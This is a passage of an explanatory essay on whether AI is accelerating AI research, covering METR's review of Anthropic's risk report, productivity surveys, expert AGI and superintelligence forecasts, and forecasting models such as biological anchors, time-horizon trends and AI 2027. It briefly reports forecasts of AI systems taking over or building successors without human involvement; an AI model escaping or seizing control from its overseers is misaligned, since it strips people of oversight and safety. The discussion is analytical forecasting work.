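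Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety commitments, treats a twofold speedup in progress as a warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. In the filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Rodriguez explains that by the time it does, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

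Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold of 2. The measured ratio of 1.9 is slightly lower, but the difference is well within the margin of error, and the policy covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. The baseline is a stronger reason to doubt that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR compared the present pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, a period it says may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. Under the policy, the baseline should be the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace before March 2024, the ratio under the policy would be lower than 1.9.

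METR also published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the same day. In it, METR agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, about three and a half months before the public could read about it.

METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It says this finding is not secure, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information arrived, and it has no confidence that it found them all. A secure finding would be important, because much of the case for gradual progress depends on such limits.

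### Why people misjudge their own speed

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than METR does. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported for the model Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR's own randomised trial, published in 2025, gives a reason to distrust such answers. In it, 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks on software they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed the saving had been 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

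The trial used the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show whether AI slows people down now. METR tried to repeat it with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers were probably faster with AI by then. METR considered the size of the estimate unreliable because many developers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they might have to work without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped them most, so leaving them out would underestimate the benefit.

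The first trial showed that people can misjudge their own speed by a factor of about 1.5, even on work they have just done. METR drew on this kind of research in a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

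Misjudgement on that scale would reduce 12 only to about 8, so most of the gap between 12 and 1.7 must have other causes. One is that AI doesn't speed up all of the work. If it made 45 percent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest alone, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of:

$$\frac{1}{0.55 + 0.45/12} \approx 1.7$$

So the polls could be accurate for the tasks that employees had in mind and still be consistent with METR's estimate.

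Another cause is that people choose different work when each task takes less time. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Someone who runs 12 experiments in the time that one used to take may feel 12 times as productive. But the one she would have run anyway was probably the most promising, and the other 11 are worth less on average.

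Counts of code have the same weakness. Suppose a team writes eight times as much code while its ideas, chips and judgement stay the same. Economists often model output as a product of inputs, each raised to an exponent that reflects its share of the work. If the exponent for code is one third, research output rises by a factor of $8^{1/3} = 2$. That would still be a large gain, but nobody could calculate it from the amount of code without knowing the exponent.

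Questions about trade-offs may produce more sober answers. In *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on its use of coding agents, OpenAI says it asked its researchers what they would give up to keep these agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its people gets as much done as the full team without agents, each person is about 1.7 times as productive, whereas the same kind of employee might well have said something like 12 in an emoji poll. The 1.7 estimate matches METR's figure partly by coincidence, since it is for a different company, and it still rests on opinions.

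### How agents perform on real internal work

OpenAI also measures how often its agents finish real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

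Naam draws a pessimistic conclusion from these data and from similar figures Google published with Gemini 4 Argon. He estimates that agents can succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

On METR's benchmark, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of 4 hours at the same success rate. Naam also extrapolated the newest models' time horizons from the Epoch index, on which a five-point gain has corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. The results are 33 times the task lengths he found at OpenAI and 41 times those he found at Google. He adds that the gap is widening, because task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict.

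Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks with people who have general programming skill, while an expert who knows the software may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of a factor of about three at OpenAI and four at Google. Naam thinks benchmarks favor tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to grade the result. METR has the same concern about its own estimate, which applies only to well-specified tasks. If real research is messier than the benchmarks, the pace of progress on the index could double while the models' usefulness to researchers speeds up much less.

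The 16-minute figure is low partly because it is based on an 80 percent success rate. By OpenAI's figures, agents succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly two hours. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, probably because agents fail at some kinds of work regardless of length. Researchers may also be handing over harder work as the agents improve, in which case success at a given length will rise more slowly than ability does.

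A low rate of unaided success is also compatible with a large benefit. Suppose that a task would take a researcher six hours. She spends half an hour briefing an agent and checking its work, and does the task herself if the agent fails. At the March success rate of 13 percent, the expected time is:

$$0.5 + 0.87 \times 6 \approx 5.7\ \text{hours}$$

At October's 35 percent success rate, it is 4.4 hours. The agent therefore made her 5 percent faster in March and 36 percent faster in October, although it failed most of the time in both months. These figures leave out anything useful she could salvage from the failures. METR heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, so Naam's data and METR's conclusion can both be right. His data are better evidence against the idea that AI could soon do the research alone.

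Researchers use the agents heavily. The median OpenAI researcher used \$2,400 worth a day in October at list prices, 62 percent more than in September, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least \$23,000 a day. These figures show how much OpenAI is willing to spend on the agents, but not what it gets in return.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Moderate rating errors wouldn't erase such a large increase, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also measures who leads a piece of work, not how much the work adds to progress, so the share could rise a long way with little effect on the pace if Claude leads mostly routine projects.

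### Measurements that would settle the matter

The simplest test is to wait for more scores. If Anthropic's index keeps rising at 29 points a year, it will gain about 15 points in the next six months. If Mythos's score was a one-time jump and the old pace has returned, the index will gain about 8. Dprkay's combination of a jump and a steeper slope would give roughly 12, which would be hard to distinguish from 15 with only a few new models.

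Scores from OpenAI might show whether reasoning training or AI assistance caused the acceleration, though more scores from Anthropic wouldn't. If reasoning training explains both companies' accelerations, OpenAI has already had its speed-up and shouldn't have another. If AI assistance is responsible, OpenAI's pace should have risen again in 2026, because its researchers also use coding agents heavily. The comparison would need scores for unreleased models from both companies on the same benchmarks.

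OpenAI has proposed a common measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to report perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. If the model gives the $i$th of $N$ tokens a probability of $p_i$, then:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently. If another model gave the same passage the same overall probability but split it into twice as many tokens, its perplexity would be $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but not the effect of different training data.

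A bigger drawback is that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz discusses OpenAI's published values in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. They barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the later model was far more capable. Most of that progress came from reasoning training and other methods used after the first stage. From GPT-5.3 onwards, perplexity improved a great deal. This could be the second acceleration at OpenAI that AI assistance would predict, and reasoning training is a less natural explanation. But larger training runs could also have produced it, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

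A company could measure AI's share directly by randomly assigning some research teams to work without AI agents for a few months, giving all the teams equal compute, and comparing how much each improved the efficiency of training. Whole teams would have to take part, since an individual's speed is a poor guide to how fast a group makes progress. But if OpenAI's researchers are right about how much the agents help them, working without them would set a team back as much as losing 40 percent of its people, and METR's follow-up trial suggests that many researchers would refuse to do it.

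An easier option is to let more people see what METR saw. Mowshowitz repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Officials could then read it without giving competitors the roadmap that McCandlish fears. They could check how METR arrived at 80 percent, and whether the redacted evidence rules out hiring, new training methods and a slow baseline as the main causes.

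## What experts forecast, and for which events

METR's report quickly changed some well-known forecasts. Before it appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to replace a leading company's entire research staff before 2029. Five days after it came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that he and the rest of the team now expected this in 2027. A few months earlier, the median expert on a large forecasting panel had forecast AGI in 2050. These dates are for different events, and the forecasters had seen different evidence.

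### Who makes the forecasts

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

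These respondents know the technical literature, but most can't see unpublished work at the leading companies. AI Impacts thinks it probably reached too few of those companies' staff, because the companies now publish less. The answers also predate GPT-5.

The main question in the AI Impacts surveys asks about "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In earlier rounds, AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so the headline date was the year in which the average probability reached 50 percent. That date was 2061 in the first round, then 2059, then 2047, and 2042 in the latest round. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents and used nearly the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

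The respondents were also very uncertain. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 round, gives an average probability of 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead questions the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers. It also has 60 superforecasters, so named for predicting geopolitical events unusually well, and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute usually reports each group's median answer. Superforecasters don't necessarily know much about AI, and Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they had recently underestimated progress by more than the experts had.

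Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and revise it at any time. The site combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Between 1,800 and 1,900 people have answered each of its two main AGI questions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that these people are unusually interested in AI, which may make their dates earlier than those of a broader group.

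The weaker of the two Metaculus questions is about when a single system will pass a set of tests that includes a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger one requires the system to pass a harder conversation test, write programs and assemble a model car. 80,000 Hours considers the stronger definition both too strict and too loose. An AI that could do most office jobs might fail because robots can't yet build the car, while an AI that passed every test might still be unable to carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea.

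The AI Futures Project is a small team that combines a mathematical model of AI progress with its members' judgement. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year. The remaining forecasters in the table below are individuals. Jack Clark of Anthropic and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, may have inside knowledge, but outsiders can't check how far it supports their forecasts. The others are LeCun, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and Patel and Mowshowitz, who write about AI for a living.

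### The current range

Only the November 2026 forecasts take METR's report into account. In the table, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

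| Who | When asked | Event | Condition | Median or other forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 |
| Karpathy | By early 2026 | AGI | None stated | About a decade away |
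| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 (80% chance) | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | As above | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | None stated | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
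| Metaculus, weaker question | July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | None | October 2032 |
| LeCun | September 2026 | Human-level intelligence | Reached with language models | Not a viable path; no date |
| Marcus | September 2026 | AGI | None stated | GPT-6 Astra isn't AGI; no date |
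| AI Futures (Lifland and colleagues) | 10 November 2026 | SAR | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures (Lifland and colleagues) | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | Presumably the same | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | None stated | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | SAR | No slowdown | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
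| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | No pause | Possible within 6–12 months; no probability |

The institute published its panel's figures in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The Metaculus dates come from the site's question list of 26 July. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* illustrates the spread behind such dates. It reports that early in 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. TechBullion also reports Karpathy's estimate. Clark's figures appeared in The Decoder in May.

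The table's statements from Marcus and LeCun are not timelines, though both men are often grouped with people who expect AGI to take a long time. In September, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported Marcus's view that GPT-6 Astra isn't AGI, but a later system could still be AGI soon. LeCun repeated his objection to language models in the French magazine Alliancy, but that objection doesn't include a date for AI built in another way.

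A small survey from October 2026 gives much earlier dates than AI Impacts does. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers and defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. About two-thirds of them thought AGI already existed (about 22 percent) or expected it within two years (24 percent) or in three to five years (19 percent). However, 52 percent also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. With so few respondents, chance could shift any of these percentages by several points, and the people who chose to answer may not be typical.

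Company targets don't belong in the table, because a company can set an ambitious target without expecting to meet it, to help it organise work and raise money. It may also judge for itself whether it has succeeded. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached an earlier target, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction.

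### What changed in November

Three months before METR's report, the AI Futures team said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that its forecasts were much the same as before, with slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them. Even the version of their model with the earliest dates then gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying a speedup that large, and call it the biggest single reason for their change of view.

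Patel changed his mind at about the same time. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He cites METR's report and AI's recent progress in mathematics.

Christiano was alarmed even before the report. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By November, he was calling for a pause and saying that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. It isn't clear what probability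 he means. Someone who thought such a disaster had a 10 percent chance of happening might well call for a pause, while still thinking the year would probably pass without a disaster.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of these changes came late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster internal progress for months. He also thinks some people are overreacting. He disagrees with AI Futures about the chance of SAR in 2027, though he wrote about the same event only a week later and used much the same evidence. The disagreement is fairly small, since he puts the chance somewhat under 50 percent and would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and still nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028.

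The November forecasts aren't independent, so the forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four people who had studied the matter separately. All four were discussing the same report, whose most important evidence the public can't see, and they also talk to each other. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who works with the AI Futures team, for help with his essay. Patel also interviewed Christiano about the same questions, and Christiano is married to Cotra, who works at METR.

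AI Futures may also need to revise its forecasts again. Mother Jones reports that, after AI Futures published its update, OpenAI released research that found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. By the comparison suggested earlier, this is evidence against AI assistance being the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration. The magazine describes the fear of a government overthrow by the following May as an outlier, and says most people in the AI safety community think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

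### Different events and real disagreement

Someone could consistently believe both Metaculus's forecast of AGI by August 2028 and the expert panel's forecast of 2050, because they define AGI differently. In 2028, a system might hold a convincing conversation, pass a mathematics exam and learn a video game, yet still be worse than a good lawyer at running a two-year case. To meet the panel's definition, it would have to beat 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law. Definitions also matter within Metaculus, where forecasters put the harder of two events four years later than the easier one.

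The condition behind the panel's date also matters. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would exist before 2100, and the date of 2050 assumes that it will. By 2050, the overall chance is therefore only about:

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

So these experts' forecasts imply that AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050. The calculation is approximate because it multiplies two group medians as if they came from one person.

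Different definitions can't explain the gap between the expert panel and AI Futures. TED-AI has to beat the top experts at virtually all tasks, so it would meet or very nearly meet the panel's definition of AGI, which requires only that AI beat 90 percent of professionals. Yet AI Futures gives TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving within about 14 months, while the panel gives AGI, the easier target, roughly a 40 percent chance within 24 years.

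A possible slowdown doesn't explain the gap either, unless AI Futures considers one almost certain. Suppose the team gives TED-AI a 50 percent chance before 2028 if nobody slows down, and the median expert on the panel gives AGI 5 percent by the same date. To agree with the panel, AI Futures would have to put the chance of a slowdown that prevented TED-AI from arriving in time at 90 percent. The panel also answered before METR's report and would probably give an earlier date if asked again. But Kokotajlo gave SAR an even chance before 2029 without the report, so new evidence probably explains only part of the difference.

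Most of the remaining difference comes from disagreement about how quickly automated research would produce AI that can do nearly everything else. Lifland and colleagues expect this to happen soon after research is automated. Someone who expects a chip shortage to limit the research, or expects skills in mathematics and programming to carry over poorly to other work, could accept an early date for SAR and still put AGI decades later.

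Experts disagree a lot even when they answer the same question. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divided the variation in their panel's forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Each made up about half. For a forecast of a date, this might mean that each expert is uncertain by about 10 years (one standard deviation) and that the experts' central dates also vary by about 10 years. The combined standard deviation is then:

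$$\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14\ \text{years}$$

If the experts settled all their disagreements, this would fall only to 10 years. The half-and-half split is an average over all the panel's questions, many of them about near-term events, so it may not hold for AGI.

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected the automation of every occupation to come 56 years after the arrival of machines that can do every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so one might expect the two dates to be close. Differences between the events or between the people asked don't easily explain the gap. AI Impacts doesn't know the reason for it, though the wording of the questions may be partly responsible.

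### From AGI to superintelligence

Few surveys have asked directly how long the step from AGI to superintelligence will take. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes one from 2012 and 2013 with 170 respondents. It asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then about machines that would greatly surpass everyone in most professions. The median estimate was a 10 percent chance that the second would follow the first within 2 years, and a 75 percent chance within 30 years. A subgroup of 29 highly cited AI researchers was more sceptical, with medians of 5 and 50 percent. The 2016 survey described earlier also found a median of 10 percent for the step happening within 2 years.

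AI Impacts has also asked respondents about an argument for an intelligence explosion, which says that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. In the 2023 round, a little over half gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. This need not conflict with the long interval that Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected. Their interval starts when AI reaches the level of a typical person, who can't do AI research, so years might pass before an explosion could begin.

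AI Futures starts the interval at a much later point in the development of AI. Its December 2025 model gave May 2031 for an "automated coder", which could replace a leading company's software engineers, and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色 (Isshiki), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The dates are a little over three years apart, but this isn't necessarily the interval the model considered most likely. Imagine three equally likely futures:

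| | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| Future B | 2031 | 2041 | 10 years |
| Future C | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |

The median dates, 2031 and 2041, are ten years apart, but the interval is only one year in two of the three futures. To forecast the interval properly, one has to calculate it separately for each simulated future.

The team's November figures imply a shorter interval. Suppose "likely" means a 70 percent chance of SAR before 2028, though it could mean anything from just over half to near certainty. If the team gives TED-AI a 50 percent chance by the same date, and TED-AI can't arrive before SAR, then the chance of TED-AI before 2028 given SAR before 2028 is $0.5/0.7$, or about 71 percent. The team would then expect the step from SAR to TED-AI to take only a few months in many cases. TED-AI isn't quite superintelligence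 as defined here, because a system could be slightly better than the top experts without far exceeding them.

Mowshowitz also thinks SAR would lead quickly to TED-AI or superintelligence. Patel expects a longer gap. He thinks AI could match the best AI researchers within months, but gives 2030 as the date for AI that matches the best experts in every field. Mother Jones quotes Cotra as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she was describing a simple extrapolation, which may not be her own forecast.

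Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel fall far short of company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. For a later round, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute wrote questions specifically about whether AI research could cause an explosion of AI capabilities. The institute commented that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

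About 6 percent of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought superintelligence already existed, 21 percent expected it in 6 to 10 years, and 13 percent expected it in more than 25 years. More of them thought recursive self-improvement already existed (26 percent) than thought AGI did (22 percent). Cybernews defined recursive self-improvement as a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. Some respondents probably had in mind the coding agents that companies now use to build their next models. Someone can believe this process has begun without expecting it to lead quickly to superintelligence.

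## How forecasters arrive at their dates

Most people who answer surveys about AGI don't show how they arrived at their dates. A few forecasters publish their calculations, so anyone can change an assumption and see how far the date moves. Typically, the forecaster picks a quantity that rises as AI improves, guesses what value it will have when the milestone arrives, and projects its growth until it reaches that value. Most disputes are about the guessed value or the growth rate.

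### Biological anchors

In Cotra's 2020 report, the quantity was computation. Her procedure had four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Cotra weighted six biological reference points, including the evolution anchor, by how plausible she found them.
2. Lower this requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
3. Project how many operations developers will be able to afford for their largest training run, given the price of chips and their willingness to spend.
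4. Find the year in which the largest run meets the requirement. Because the requirement is a range, the result is a probability for each year.

Cotra's median was about 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, even 2040 now looks late to most people who expect current methods to succeed, and most of the error came from her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the gain was closer to 200 percent, so effective compute (the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use them) grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

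Suppose that a transformative model needs $10^{12}$ times the effective compute of the largest training run in 2020. The wait at each growth rate is:

$$\frac{\ln 10^{12}}{\ln 3.6} \approx 21.6\ \text{years} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\ln 10^{12}}{\ln 10.7} \approx 11.7\ \text{years}$$

The slower rate gives a date around 2042 and the faster one around 2032. Correcting only the figure for algorithms would have given 2033.

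Cotra started from the finding that the computing power needed for a fixed standard of image recognition halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimize for something nobody has built yet. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be about ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

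Many critics focused on the anchors, which look stranger than the growth rates but affect the date less. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a compute requirement set ten times too high makes the date only about a year too late, but an error in the growth rate adds up every year. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research also pointed out that Cotra used single values for some of the most important growth rates, which made the forecast too confident. The forecast gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median in a typical forecast today.

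In 2023, Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI's contribution to research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With newer data on spending, chips and algorithms, his version gives about 2030. The method's weakest assumption is that an AI system will be transformative once its training uses about as much computation as some biological process, and forecasters can't test it with better data.

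### Extending the time-horizon trend

Many forecasters now extrapolate what AI systems can do, so they no longer need a comparison with brains. The best-known data come from METR, which gives the same tasks, mostly in programming, to AI agents and to skilled people. It records how long people take and fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. A simple curve of this kind is:

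$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is 50 percent, so $h$ is the model's 50 percent time horizon. In spring 2026, METR put this horizon at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. Together with the model's 80 percent horizon of 4 hours, that estimate implies $k$ is about 1, so the model should succeed on about two-thirds of 8-hour tasks but 9 percent of 160-hour ones.

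To get a date, a forecaster plots each model's horizon against its release date, estimates how long the horizon takes to double, and extends the trend to a target. If $d$ is the doubling time in months, the wait from a 16-hour horizon is:

$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target in hours}}{16}\right)$$

The table gives the wait for two targets, counted from April 2026.

| Doubling time | One work-month (167 hours) | One work-year (2,000 hours) |
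|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months (February 2027) | 21 months (January 2028) |
| 4 months | 14 months (June 2027) | 28 months (August 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (April 2028) | 49 months (May 2030) |

The dates differ by more than three years, and forecasters have defended every value in the table. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that after METR's January 2026 update, horizons appeared to be growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The post forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly.

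Forecasters also have to choose what success rate to require. An automated researcher that fails half the time may not be much use, but requiring 80 percent success lowers the starting horizon from 16 hours to 4. The forecast then needs two more doublings, which makes every date in the table 6 to 14 months later.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the true figure was 32 hours, every date in the table moves one doubling time earlier. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and time. He feared that nobody would then be able to tell steady growth from a sudden acceleration.

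The weakest assumption is that AI can do the job once it reaches a particular horizon. Kokotajlo wondered whether automating a company's programming would take a horizon of one month or a hundred years. At a doubling time of four months, AI would reach the second almost three and a half years after the first. Horizons may also be much shorter on real research tasks than on benchmarks. If they were always a thirtieth as long, roughly the gap that Naam found, AI would reach a given horizon on real tasks about five doublings, or 20 months, later than on benchmarks.

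The growth could also slow down, as all exponential growth eventually does, but it is hard to predict when. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a team at the Wharton business school that fitted flattening curves to METR's data in early 2026. The next model released was well above the team's projection.

### titotal's critique of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published a more elaborate version of this method in April 2025, with its *AI 2027* scenario. The project forecast when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task that a leading company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. It made one forecast by extending METR's trend, and another by estimating when AI would reach top scores on a benchmark of research tasks, then adding time for the skills the benchmark leaves out.

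In the trend method, Lifland and his co-authors gave 45 percent weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The time for $n$ doublings is then:

$$4 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^{n}}{0.1}\ \text{months}$$

The horizon goes from 16 hours to a work-year in 21 months instead of 28, and after 40 months it is infinite. This 40-month figure doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so a model limited to one-minute tasks today would reach an infinite horizon on the same day if its first doubling also took four months.

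In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a critic trained as a physicist, argued that this superexponential curve lacked a good justification, that many other curves fit the same data, and that the model didn't match earlier progress when run backwards. titotal advised against basing major life decisions on such a model and recommended plans that work across a very wide range of dates. Another modeller, in *The practical value of flawed models*, had also distrusted the curve and set its probability to about zero in his own runs.

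The AI 2027 forecasters accepted some of this criticism. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they acknowledge a bug that had made the median about nine months too early. Fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved the trend method's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent.

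They defended the superexponential curve, however, and even said they should have given it more weight. METR measures a task by how long people take to do it, so an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If AI ever gets that good, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Lifland also argues that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks requires few new skills, since both depend on planning and persistence. These are good arguments that the trend will eventually curve upwards, but they don't show that it has started to, or how sharply it will.

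The date depends heavily on whether the trend is superexponential or exponential. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, a superexponential trend put automated coding in 2029, and an exponential one put it in 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, the exponential trend gave 2030.

Lifland replied that nobody can avoid assuming something about timelines when making life decisions. Someone who decides to go to law school without considering AI has in effect assumed that AGI won't make the degree worthless before it pays off. This is a good reason to make a forecast, but it doesn't justify trusting any particular one. Corrections can move a forecast by more than two years, which supports titotal's advice to plan for a wide range of dates.

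### The AI Futures Model

The team replaced this model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which simulates thousands of possible futures. In each, the model draws random values for its uncertain assumptions and divides progress into three stages:

- Coding. The stage ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace a leading company's whole programming staff.
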